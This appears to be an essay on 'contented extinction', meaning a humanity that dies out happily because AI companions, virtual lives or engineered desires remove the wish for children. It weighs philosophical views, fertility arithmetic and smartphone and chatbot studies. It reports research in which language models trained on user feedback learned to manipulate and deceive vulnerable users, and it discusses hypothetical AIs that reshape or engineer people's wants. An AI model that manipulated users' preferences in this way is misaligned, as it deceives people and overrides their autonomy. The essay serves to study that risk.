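# Contented human extinction through preferences shaped by AI

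## What contented extinction is, and the terms for judging it

Contented extinction is an end of humanity in which people choose to stop having children, nobody kills or forces anybody, and the last people are satisfied with their lives and with humanity's ending. The idea belongs to existential ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether human extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong, and why. Artificial intelligence may give people new reasons not to want children, or may remove the desire for them. A person might prefer an artificial partner, a simulated world or a digital copy of themselves to family life, and be happy with the choice.

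Writers have already sketched such endings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI aftermath scenarios*, a list of possible futures with superintelligent machines, includes "Descendants", in which AIs replace humans but give them "a graceful exit", and people feel toward the machines as proud parents feel toward a gifted child. In *A gentle apocalypse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, games and AI friends adapt to each user until people find other humans, who have needs of their own, tiresome. By then people feel they ought to have real babies, much as they feel they ought to eat better. Most of humanity will "peacefully and happily die off", and the author wonders whether that is so bad.

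Contented extinction is hard to judge because the most familiar objections to extinction don't apply to it. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) gives four reasons extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never exist, rational life and civilization would disappear, people alive at the time would suffer or die, and they would experience psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count if morality is a matter of what people can justify to one another. But contented extinction involves no trauma by definition, and no deaths except from old age. Anyone who still thinks it a catastrophe needs another reason, perhaps how the AI changed what people want or the loss of everything that would have come after.

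### Five cases

Five hypothetical cases help separate those two suspicions. In all of them, lives go well, births stop, and the last person dies of old age. The cases differ in why nobody wants children. In four, the reason is a shaped preference, meaning one that a person would not have, or not as strongly, without the influence of an AI system.

In the *companion case*, people prefer AI partners to human ones. Companies designed these partners to hold their users' attention. Nobody set out to lower the birth rate, but people end up childless because they don't form couples. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI companions, gives the premise some support. It suggests that a constantly available and accommodating partner can make the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile.

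In the *virtual-life case*, people live in simulated worlds that they find more rewarding than the physical one. Some raise simulated children there and think of themselves as parents. They don't feel they have given anything up.

In the *upload case*, people come to prefer life as uploads, which are digital minds made by copying the structure and workings of a person's brain. Nobody can make an upload today. People stop having biological children, and the last biological human dies of old age while the uploads keep running. Whether the uploads are humanity's successors is disputed.

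In the *engineered case*, the starkest, an AI directly alters people's desires so that nobody wants children. Human partners, houses, schools and free time are as available as before. Philosophers would probably disagree less if the AI had used force, but it didn't, and afterwards nobody minds. The result is an engineered preference, meaning a shaped preference that a person or an AI produced on purpose.

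The last case is the *unshaped case*, in which people decide to end humanity after free reflection and without any AI influence. Some people already think humanity should end. Moynihan (2020), in *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe?*, points to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose founder thinks our disappearance would end the harm we do to each other and to ecosystems. He also mentions the South African philosopher David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence always harms them and that we should stop procreating.

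The unshaped case serves as a control. Suppose someone finds the companion case appalling. If the unshaped case appalls them just as much, they object to the end of humanity itself, regardless of the AI's role. If they find the unshaped case acceptable (sad, maybe, but up to the people concerned), they object to the shaping. Many people will probably have both objections, and the difference between their two verdicts then reflects how much worse they think the shaping makes the outcome.

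This comparison works best when only one thing changes between the cases. The companion and engineered cases come close to that, but the upload case also leaves digital minds behind, and the virtual-life case changes what people's lives contain as well as where their wants came from. A fairer control for those two is a variant of the unshaped case in which people reflect freely and then choose the same digital or virtual ending.

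### How long it would take

Extinction through low birth rates is a matter of repeated multiplication. Suppose every woman has *f* children, half of them girls, and all the children live to have children of their own. Each generation is then *f*/2 times the size of the one before. A starting population *N* shrinks after *n* generations to

*N* × (*f*/2)ⁿ

and it reaches one person when *n* = log *N* / log(2/*f*).

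At one child per woman, each generation is half the size of the last, so a population of 8.2 billion falls to one person in about 33 generations (2^33 is about 8.6 billion). That is roughly a thousand years if a generation is thirty years. At 0.2 children per woman, each generation is a tenth the size of the last, and the same decline takes about 10 generations, or roughly three hundred years. With no births, the population dies out in one lifetime.

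These are round figures. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to hold steady, because some children die before they can become parents. Using 2.1 instead of 2 reduces the 33 generations to 31. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) ran a fuller model that tracks age groups. It puts the last person in the year 3607 if world fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, and in 2647 if it settles at 0.6, which Dougan gives as South Korea's current rate. The species would probably be unable to recover well before then, because a very small population lacks the genetic diversity to persist. Estimates of the smallest population that could persist range from 150 to 40,000 people. At one child per woman, a population of 8.2 billion would fall below 40,000 after 18 generations and below 150 after 26.

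These sums estimate how long extinction would take, not how likely it is. Humanity may well have dropped below replacement this year, as IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports, but a rate below replacement leads to extinction only if it stays there for centuries. Dougan thinks it will, and calls extinction the only plausible outcome. The sums don't support that conclusion, because they take the birth rate as given and treat humanity as one uniform group. A minority that went on having three children per woman would make up a larger share of each generation, until its birth rate determined the average. Even *A gentle apocalypse* allows for "minor factions" that limit AI and live apart, and if those factions keep having children, humanity won't die out. Contented extinction therefore requires the preference for childlessness to reach practically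 everyone and to last.

The pace also affects who lives through the extinction. If births stop entirely, it involves only people who were already alive when it began. At one child per woman, about thirty more generations are born during the decline, and in the shaped cases they grow up among AI systems that influence what they want from the start.

### Bad, wrong, and good for someone

An outcome is bad if it is worse than the alternative, and an act is wrong if it violates what people owe one another. A wrong act can occur without a bad outcome, and vice versa. An AI company that secretly removed its customers' wish for children would wrong them, even if they all ended up happier. If everybody freely chose to be childless, it would be hard to name anyone who had been wronged, yet the result might still be far worse than humanity continuing.

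"Worse than the alternative" is deliberately comparative. When the philosophy site Daily Nous announced a survey in *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, one reader complained about the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good." The statement could mean that such a world would be good in itself, or only that it would be better than a world with people in it. Some philosophers hold only the second view. Simon Knutsson, for example, regards an empty world as the best possible one but declines to call it good.

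Whether one outcome is worse than another often depends on how well people's lives go, which philosophers call welfare. There are three main theories of welfare. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them.

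The theories disagree about the five cases. Take a man who has spent forty happy years with an AI partner that feels nothing for him. A hedonist counts all of that happiness as good for him. For a desire theorist, it depends on what he wanted. He got it if he wanted a certain kind of evening, but not if he wanted someone to love him, however it felt. On an objective list that includes mutual love, his life lacked something important. The engineered case raises a different problem for desire theories, because the AI there satisfies people partly by removing a want that might have gone unsatisfied, and it isn't obvious that this makes anyone better off.

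The stipulation that lives go well in all five cases means that people enjoy their lives and are satisfied with them. It can't also guarantee every item on an objective list, because for some lists the absence of real children or real partners is the issue.

### What has to disappear

"Extinction" is ambiguous too. In the simplest, biological sense, humanity is extinct when the last member of *Homo sapiens* has died. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, doubts that this is all people mean. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but most of what people value about humanity would be gone.

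The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines terminal extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not the species leaves successors. Final extinction also requires that there are no successors. In the comments under the Daily Nous announcement, Torres uses "terminal extinction" in a way that already includes having no successors, but the 2023 definitions are more useful because they keep the two ideas separate. The unshaped case is both terminal and final. The upload case is terminal, and it is final only if uploads don't count as successors. The companion, virtual-life and engineered cases are terminal, but they may leave capable AI systems running after the last person dies, so whether they are final depends on whether those systems count as successors.

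### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres's most useful distinction for this subject is between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, introduces it with two people who agree that extinction through a pandemic would be bad. One is thinking of the suffering and the eight billion lives cut short, while the other is also thinking of all the people who would never exist. Because both judge the pandemic to be bad, the example doesn't reveal how deeply they differ.

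Derek Parfit's thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) comes closer. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the larger one. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second eliminates humanity's entire future. But the two wars also differ in how many people they kill. Contented extinction is a purer test of how much losing that future matters, because it ends humanity without killing anyone.

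In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) lays out three positions that follow from the distinction. All three are compatible with what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it causes suffering or involuntary early death.

On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad, and "extinction" is only a name for what happens when enough people die or stay childless. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. Equivalence views often rest on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who does or will exist. Nobody is around to suffer from Being Extinct, so on this view it harms no one.

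*Further-loss views* hold that Being Extinct is also a source of badness. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, the loss is future welfare. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, and on this view good lives for those people would far outweigh anything that happens to the last few billion. Other further-loss theorists point to the loss of science and art, to unfinished projects, or to the disappearance of what may be the only moral agents in the universe. On all these views, a gentle ending can still be terrible. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

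On *pro-extinctionist views*, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most defenders of these views still care a great deal about how extinction happens. Benatar separates "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children. The unshaped case is close to what he recommends. The engineered case is harder for pro-extinctionists to welcome, since many of them rule out methods that violate people's autonomy.

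Equivalence theorists need not approve of every contented extinction, partly because the contentment has to be real. Torres warns that knowing the world is ending could cause a kind of despair that no ordinary disaster does. Benatar expects the last generation's lives to be so hard that creating a few more people to ease the decline might be justified. For extinction to be contented, this problem would have to be solved, presumably with machines to grow the food and look after the old.

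One of Torres's examples shows a second difficulty, which comes from the shaping. A superintelligent AI has a "superpower" of social manipulation and uses it to convince everyone that Benatar is right about birth. People stop having children, and the species fades away over 120 years. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, provided the AI relied on "genuinely good philosophical arguments" and coerced nobody. But that proviso changes the example, because an AI that wins people over with good arguments gives them something close to the unshaped case, while one that manipulates them is nearer to the engineered case, even if both endings are equally painless and welcome. On a strict reading of the equivalence view, neither outcome is worse than the other, because only suffering and early death count and neither ending has any. An equivalence theorist who objects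 to the manipulation has to say that it wrongs the people manipulated, or add to the list of things that can make Going Extinct bad.

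## How AI companions and virtual lives might lead people to have fewer children

AI companions could reduce births in several ways. People with artificial partners might stop looking for human ones, or spend so much time on screens that they rarely meet anybody. They might come to expect more from a partner than a human can give. As parents became rarer, childlessness might seem normal, and even people with no interest in AI partners might lose interest in parenthood. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and the best of it concerns how smartphones affect the way people spend time. No study seems to have measured whether AI companions affect births, marriage rates or the wish for children.

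### Replacing the search for a partner

Romantic use of chatbots is fairly common among young adults. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, so an AI partner doesn't always replace a human one. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a review of the research, notes that the evidence on romantic use is observational. Researchers have questioned users and read their posts, but they haven't randomly assigned AI partners to some people and compared them with the rest.

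Cause and effect are hard to separate when people who use AI companions are single. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,506 of the most popular posts on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members. In 72.1% of the posts, the writer was single or mentioned no human partner. But some of those writers may have had a partner they didn't mention, and others were probably single before they used a chatbot. Only 1.1% of the posts described the AI as having replaced human relationships. That figure could well be too low, since members go to the forum for support and often face mockery elsewhere. The study also used a language model to sort the posts, and its labels matched a second model's only moderately well.

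The forum is more informative about how these relationships begin. Posts about falling into one by accident (10.2%) outnumbered posts about seeking one out (6.5%), and many of the accidental relationships started with somebody using a chatbot for work. So people in the companion case might never get around to looking for a human partner, without ever deciding to give up on having one.

AI relationships turned out differently among the 16 people interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance*. Six were no longer in them. One woman turned to a chatbot after a breakup and deleted it about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Another said her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A third felt her companion was so close to her ideal that she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family.

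The third woman's attitude doesn't fit the theory well. She has stopped looking for love among humans, but she hasn't ruled out marriage and might have as many children as she would have had anyway. Some of the Reddit posters already had children, including one who introduced an AI boyfriend to their two kids. An AI partner can replace romance without replacing parenthood. How often it replaces both depends on how many people want children only as part of a romantic relationship with another human, which neither study measured.

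### Less time with other people

Births depend on people meeting, and three economics papers from 2026 tried to find out whether smartphones have got in the way.

In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) tested whether the iPhone reduced births in the United States. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone there only through the phone company AT&T, so people outside AT&T's network had little use for one. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where the network reached more than 90% of residents with 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10%. If the iPhone reduced births, a gap between the two groups should have opened in 2008, when the first babies conceived after the launch were born.

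Between 2007 and 2011, teen births fell by 26.0% in the well-covered counties and by 13.8% in the others. But the covered counties were much more urban, and births may have been falling faster in cities for other reasons. Myers and Hooper corrected for this in two separate ways. One method gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in race, urban population and voting. The other weighted the uncovered counties so that their birth trend before the iPhone ran parallel to that of the covered counties.

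Access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% among women aged 20 to 24, depending on the method. The effects on older women were mostly smaller. Myers and Hooper calculate that the iPhone accounts for 33–52% of the fall in births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 between 2007 and 2011.

Jennifer Dowd (2026), in her newsletter *Data for Health*, denies that this is a natural experiment, and AT&T didn't choose at random where to build its network. The best answer to that worry is to compare AT&T with its rivals Verizon and Sprint, which couldn't offer the iPhone until 2011. If mobile coverage only marked places where births were falling anyway, Verizon and Sprint coverage should also predict a decline, but in 2008 and 2009 it didn't, at least among women under 25.

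However, one of the two corrections weights a few unusual counties so heavily that it effectively relies on only 77 counties. Births to young women in the covered counties began to fall in 2006, a year too early for phones to be the cause, and the size of the estimate depends heavily on how one treats that early decline. There was also no effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if phones generally keep people apart. Some effect on young women seems likely, but the 33–52% figure deserves less confidence.

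*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) found that, across 128 countries, the fall in teen births typically sped up around the time smartphones arrived. In 19 high-income countries, the median teen birth rate was falling by 0.3% a year in 2007 and by at least 6% a year in the mid-2010s. To estimate the causal effect within the United States, the paper used differences in terrain. Phone networks are expensive to build in hills and mountains, so rugged counties got worse coverage for reasons unrelated to teenagers. Across 3,084 counties, ten extra percentage points of 4G coverage made the 2003–2018 fall in teen births 9.8 percentage points larger.

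This method works only if terrain affects teen births solely through digital networks. Rugged counties are also poorer, and poverty might affect teen births separately. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo reasonably leave income out of their main estimate because good coverage itself raises incomes. But when they include it, the estimate shrinks by about 65%, so if poverty does have a separate effect, the effect of digital networks is probably much smaller than the main estimate.

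They also report no response among women over 25 in the typical country. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they measured each age group against its country's overall birth rate. Women over 25 have most of the babies, so their births will track the overall rate regardless of how phones affect them.

Critics point out that the decline began before smartphones. Reason (2026) calls the theory a moral panic that ignores feminism and economics. The economist Theodore Joyce, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Smartphones Might Be Playing a Role in the United States' Declining Birth Rate*, notes that teen births have been falling since the 1990s and considers the link speculative. This is a good objection to the view that phones explain everything, but Hudson and Moscoso Boedo say only that smartphones accelerated a decline that was already under way.

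If smartphones lowered the birth rate, they did so as a side effect of being a pleasant alternative to going out. Nobody at Apple was trying to lower it. AI companions could have the same unintended effect, and a companion that talks back could be an even better alternative to going out.

But the resemblance is limited. Much of the recent American decline has been in unintended births, so phones may have changed how often people got pregnant without changing how many children they wanted. Some of the missing births may also come later. American women born in 1990 had 1.62 children on average by age 33, while those born in 1975 ended up with 2.16. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that at current rates the younger group would have about 0.38 more, for a total of 2.0, which is a small but real drop.

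The effect is also tiny compared with the decline in births that extinction would require. Myers and Hooper estimate a 4.8% reduction across all women of childbearing age, which would lower a birth rate of 1.62 children per woman to 1.54.

People in the smartphone era also don't seem especially contented. Using the same terrain method, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in 4G coverage added between 2.7 and 4.0 teen suicides per 100,000, compared with an average of 13.9. People have a reason to stop using a technology that isolates them and makes them miserable, but AI companions might not have these effects. Most of the people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought their AI relationship had been good for them, although some also compared it to an addiction.

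### From shallow connections to virtual lives

Teen births are a small part of the total, so the effect on lasting partnerships matters more. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) argues that digital technology has made shallow connections nearly effortless, so people put less time into the deep ones that lead to marriage and children. Among Americans aged 25 to 34, time spent on games and computer leisure rose from 16 minutes a day in 2003 to 50 in 2024. Again using terrain, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 reduced the share of women who had ever married by 34 percentage points, a very large effect. In their economic model, keeping phones at their 2007 price eliminates 43% of the fall in American fertility since that year.

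A drop in the number of couples will reduce births more in some countries than in others. *Wide and Shallow* attributes 70% of the American decline in children per adult to fewer people being married. But in Finland, about three-quarters of the fall in first births after 2010 happened among people who were already in couples. If Finland's pattern becomes typical, then to cause most of the decline, AI would have to change what couples want as well as replace the search for a partner.

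According to *Wide and Shallow*, digital technology can provide stimulation, validation and a sense of company, but it can't provide physical attachment, practical help around the house, someone to share financial risks with, or a child. An AI companion is much better than a smartphone at providing the first three. A virtual life could also offer a substitute for the child. Crude versions already exist. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* mentions earlier research in which AI companions proposed marriage and simulated pregnancy. It is unknown whether a simulated child would satisfy someone who wanted a real one or strengthen that desire.

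### Higher standards for human partners

An AI partner never gets tired or has a bad day at work. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could carry unrealistic expectations from such relationships into their dealings with humans. This is an argument rather than a finding, but some of the people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* describe this happening. One man realized he wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient." Another treated the chatbot Grok as a perfect model and found that it made human flaws easier to notice.

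The same interviews suggest that AI companions can change what people offer a partner as well as what they expect from one. One woman who had grown used to constant reassurance found it harder to comfort other people. If many users changed in the same way, they would want more patient partners while becoming less patient themselves, and fewer couples would form even if nobody preferred the AI to a human partner.

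Other users had the opposite experience. One woman called her AI relationship a trial run and said the confidence it gave her helped her make friends when she started college. Another learned from a chatbot that she wanted a boyfriend who listened, which seems a reasonable standard. People with higher standards may leave bad relationships and form better ones later. Births would fall only if many of them waited too long or never found anyone, and researchers would have to follow users for years to find out.

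### When childlessness becomes normal

The least supported step is the idea that childlessness spreads because other people are childless. It is plausible, because having children is easier when your friends have them and when playgrounds and schools are nearby. But the closest thing to a detailed account is Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model of how teenagers moved from meeting in person to meeting on their phones.

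Let *m* be the share of teenagers who spend their free time on the phone. For any one teenager, meeting in person is worth

α(1 − *m*) + θ

where α is the value of having everyone else there and θ is that teenager's own taste for meeting in person. Being on the phone is worth

β + δ*m* − *p*

where β is the phone's basic appeal, δ is the value of having everyone else online, and *p* is the price. A teenager chooses the phone if θ is no higher than

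β − *p* − α + (δ + α)*m*.

This threshold rises with *m*, so every teenager who switches to the phone makes it more attractive for the rest to follow.

If these social effects are strong compared with the differences in taste, a small change in price can change what nearly everybody does. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo illustrate this with α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2, and with tastes that follow a bell-shaped (logistic) curve with a scale of 0.3. Suppose the average taste is zero and the price starts high. When the price has fallen to about 1.46, only 11% of teenagers are on their phones, but if it falls any further, the share jumps to almost 100%. A small rise in price doesn't reverse the jump. The price would have to rise above 2.54 before most teenagers stopped using their phones.

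The same model could be applied to parenthood, with *m* as the share of childless people and a better AI companion in place of a cheaper phone. It would explain how a preference for childlessness could spread to people who never used a companion, and why it might be hard to reverse. But this would only be an analogy, since the model describes where teenagers meet and its numbers are illustrative. It also has an important limit, because *m* is the share among a person's own peers. A community that keeps mostly to itself has its own *m* and can go on having children while everyone around it stops.

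### China's rules on companion chatbots

China's July 2026 rules on companion chatbots concern the first of these steps, the replacement of human company. Some reporters and analysts think the country's low birth rate motivated the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China gave other aims in the draft it published for comment in December 2025, namely the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest, and the legal rights of citizens and organizations. The draft barred companies from designing the services with the goal of replacing social interaction, and it required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

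A government that wanted more babies might well write such rules, but so might one worried only about addiction. The demographic motive is a reasonable guess. Even if it is right, officials' fears are not evidence that companions reduce births.

### How AI might raise births

AI could also increase births, most obviously by helping people find partners. The record of earlier matching technology isn't encouraging. *Wide and Shallow* cites a study that found a sharp rise in casual sex but no effect on long-term partnerships as the dating app Tinder spread through American colleges. An AI matchmaker might do better if it had detailed information about its users and was designed to form lasting couples, but a company that earns money from people who are still searching has little reason to build one.

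Better fertility medicine would help people who want children and can't have them. It might also let someone with an AI partner become a parent alone, which would undercut the assumption that people who give up human romance won't have children. But it wouldn't lead people to have children they don't want, and in a contented extinction almost everyone would prefer not to have them.

Help with childcare is more promising because it could affect what people want. Many people might want a second child if a machine did the laundry and looked after the baby at night. The nearest evidence is a review, cited by Myers and Hooper, of about two dozen studies in which benefits worth an extra 10% of household income raised birth rates by 0.5–4.1%, and by less in the long run. Very good AI childcare would be worth far more, so its effect could be larger. It would still mostly help people who had a partner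 and were already considering a child.

### Selection for wanting children

The most serious objection to the companion and virtual-life cases is that the fall in population may be temporary. A minority that keeps having children will eventually outnumber everyone else if their children also resist AI partners.

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks is one of the few people to have looked at AI from this angle. In *Smaller brains?* (2024), he observes that most predictions pit humanity as a whole against a single AI opponent. Such predictions leave out the differences between humans, which selection acts on.

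Selection for larger families can work quickly. Suppose that 99% of people have one child per woman, 1% have three, and children always follow their parents' pattern. The majority halves in each generation while the minority grows by half, so the ratio of minority to majority triples. The minority makes up 45% of the population after four generations and 71% after five. The total population falls from 8.2 billion to a little under 900 million after five generations, or about 150 years, and then begins to rise, so humanity would survive the collapse.

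The weak point is the assumption that children follow their parents. Let *r* be the share of the minority's children who grow up to want large families themselves, and let *f* be the number of children per woman in the minority. Ignoring early deaths and converts from outside, the minority grows only if

*r* × *f*/2 > 1.

With three children per woman, *r* has to be more than two-thirds for the minority to grow. If the minority loses more than a third of the children in each generation to AI companions, it shrinks too, though more slowly than everyone else. With seven children per woman, it can lose up to about 70% of them without shrinking.

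The outcome depends on whether AI systems get better at attracting young people faster than communities get better at keeping them. Selection helps the communities, since the families that lose the fewest children to AI will have the most descendants. But each step of selection takes decades, and companies can release a better companion every few months. A community could avoid this competition by keeping AI away from its children altogether. AI companions would lead to extinction only if no sizable group managed this for several centuries, which is hard to believe when nobody is directing the process.

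Selection could not work in the engineered case, where an AI directly removes the desire for children from everybody, because nobody who still wanted children would be left to produce a next generation. If some people had children before the change reached them, the AI could alter the children as well, which amounts to setting *r* at zero. Parents' genes, religion and example would then make no difference, however strongly they had favored big families.

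This is far more than any current AI system can do. An AI that set out to cause a contented extinction would have to reach everyone, because a few thousand people it missed could restart the population. With four children per woman, their numbers would double every generation. But the AI would only have to keep this up for a single lifetime, whereas an accidental extinction of this kind would require the right conditions to persist by chance for hundreds of years.

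## How AI systems change what people want

AI systems can influence what a person wants in at least four ways. One is to give the person reasons to change their mind, which they can think about and reject. For example, if a 30-year-old woman who hopes to have two children talks to an AI companion every evening, the companion might give her an accurate account of how little new parents sleep, or one of Benatar's arguments against procreation.

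An AI system might also change her options. Suppose a company releases a virtual world in which she can raise a simulated child. She can now compare that with raising a real one, and her wish for a real child may weaken even though nobody has argued against it.

Habit and dependence change what she wants more slowly. She starts to miss the companion on evenings without it, and she gradually stops going to places where she might have met a partner. A few years later she may notice that she rarely thinks about having children.

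Finally, an AI might alter her desires directly, perhaps by designing a drug or a brain implant that removes her wish to have children. The change wouldn't depend on her learning anything or getting used to anything.

In the companion case, preferences change mostly through dependence, while the virtual-life and upload cases begin with new options. In the engineered case, preferences are altered directly. Torres's example of an AI that talks everybody out of having children relies on reasons, provided the arguments are good.

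Some influences, such as nudges, don't fit into one category. A nudge changes what people choose without changing their options, as when an employer enrolls staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that nudges may be weaker than commonly believed, and that some researchers find no evidence that they work after correcting for publication bias. But unlike a pension form, which nudges a person once, an AI companion could nudge her every evening in words that had already worked on her.

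People who are unsure what they want are probably the easiest to influence. Psychologists have found that people often value an option more after choosing it. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. If the same is true of parenthood, AI would have more effect on people who might like a child someday than on people who have always wanted one.

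### How training on satisfaction can change the user

An AI system can change what people want without anyone intending it. Many systems learn partly from users' reactions, with training making responses more common if they resemble ones that users clicked on or rated highly. Clicks and ratings can improve because the system gets better at giving people what they want, or because people come to want what the system is good at giving. For example, a chatbot will struggle to satisfy a woman who wants a husband, since it can't go on dates for her, but it can easily satisfy her if she comes to want another evening with the chatbot instead.

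In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, though nobody had told them to. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated ones.

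Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of the problem. In the usual model of an AI making decisions, a fixed reward function scores each outcome according to what the person wants. In theirs, the person's wants are part of the situation that the AI can affect. Let *s* be the state of the world, θ the person's wants (along with the beliefs and moods that influence them) and *a* the AI's action. At each step, these determine the probability of the next state *s*′ and the next wants θ′:

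P(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ. An action can therefore change the standard by which later actions get their scores.

In the simplest example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob's reaction to the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and his reaction to each one after that scores +100. If the AI's score is the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him gives it a positive total by the third step.

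Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the AI can change a person's wants once and can't change them back. If the AI can satisfy the new wants better on average than the old ones, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score higher by making the change. The higher average eventually makes up for any initial loss, however large.

The same arithmetic applies to a companion app. Suppose the app can help a user find a human partner, deepen her attachment to the companion, or leave things as they are. Score each option by the wants she starts with and by the wants she would have after growing attached:

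| Option | By her starting wants | By her later wants |
|---|---|---|
| Help her find a partner | 8 | 8 |
| Deepen her attachment | 3 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |

A system scored only on her later satisfaction will deepen the attachment, because that scores 9 rather than 8. Judged by what she wanted at the start, this is the worst option.

A system that adds up her satisfaction month by month may make the same choice. Suppose the numbers are points per month, and her wants change after the first month. Over *n* months, deepening the attachment earns 3 + 9(*n* − 1) points, while finding a partner earns 8*n*. The totals are equal after six months, and deepening the attachment has the higher total from the seventh.

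Developers could try to prevent a system from changing what people want by training it to look only a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues show that this is unreliable. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it. Planning further ahead discourages clickbait, but it also increases the system's incentive to change people's tastes slowly.

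### Whose wants should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for scoring an AI that can change its user, and they find problems with all of them.

Scoring an AI by the person's starting wants gives a sensible answer in the companion example, since the app would help the user find a partner. But it can lock people into wants they would otherwise outgrow. Someone who is certain at nineteen that they never want children may feel differently at thirty-two, and an AI scored by what they wanted at nineteen would try to prevent that change. Starting wants can also be bad for the person who has them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. If a person grew up with AI companions, even their starting wants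 are partly a product of AI.

Scoring an AI by what people want later lets it make any change that they will approve of afterwards. In the engineered case, an AI could remove everyone's desire for children and still get excellent scores from everyone. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the common method of training chatbots on human ratings, where people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

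A more cautious standard allows only changes that are acceptable by both the old wants and the new ones. Carroll and colleagues propose a version called ParetoUD. It requires an AI's behavior to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. Among the options that pass this test, the AI must reject any option if another is at least as good by every set of wants and better by at least one. In the table, finding a partner passes because it scores 8 in both columns, compared with 5 for doing nothing. Deepening the attachment fails because its score of 3 is below 5.

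This works well with these numbers, but small changes to them cause problems. Suppose growing attached to the companion would make the user dislike dating, so that finding a partner scores only 4 by her later wants. Then both options fail, and the app must refuse to help her because of wants she doesn't have and may never have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy in many situations.

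The standard can also be too permissive. For a very lonely user, doing nothing might score 2 in both columns. Deepening the attachment is then an improvement by both her starting wants and her later ones. Finding a partner is better than attachment by her starting wants but worse by her later ones, so neither option beats the other, and the standard allows the app to choose attachment. If enough people were that lonely, the companion case could happen even if the app met the standard for every user.

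The other standards include scoring by what the person would have wanted without the AI. This is appealing if the worry is about shaped preferences. But it rules out scoring a teacher or therapist by the better wants they help someone develop, and after a few generations of AI companions nobody would know what people would have wanted without them. Another option is to score by one privileged set of wants, such as those a person would have after correcting their biases, but then somebody has to decide which wants those are.

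You can't tell good influence from bad by the scores alone. A man who doesn't want children might rate fatherhood a 3 before he has a daughter and a 9 once he loves her. The companion app gets the same scores for deepening an attachment, yet many people would approve of one change and object to the other. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that telling a different story about the same numbers can make an influence look acceptable. The difference must therefore lie in something the scores don't measure, such as how the change happened.

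### What experiments have found

The best experimental evidence on how AI companions affect what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They examined whether liking and wanting diverge. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can want something more and more while enjoying it less.

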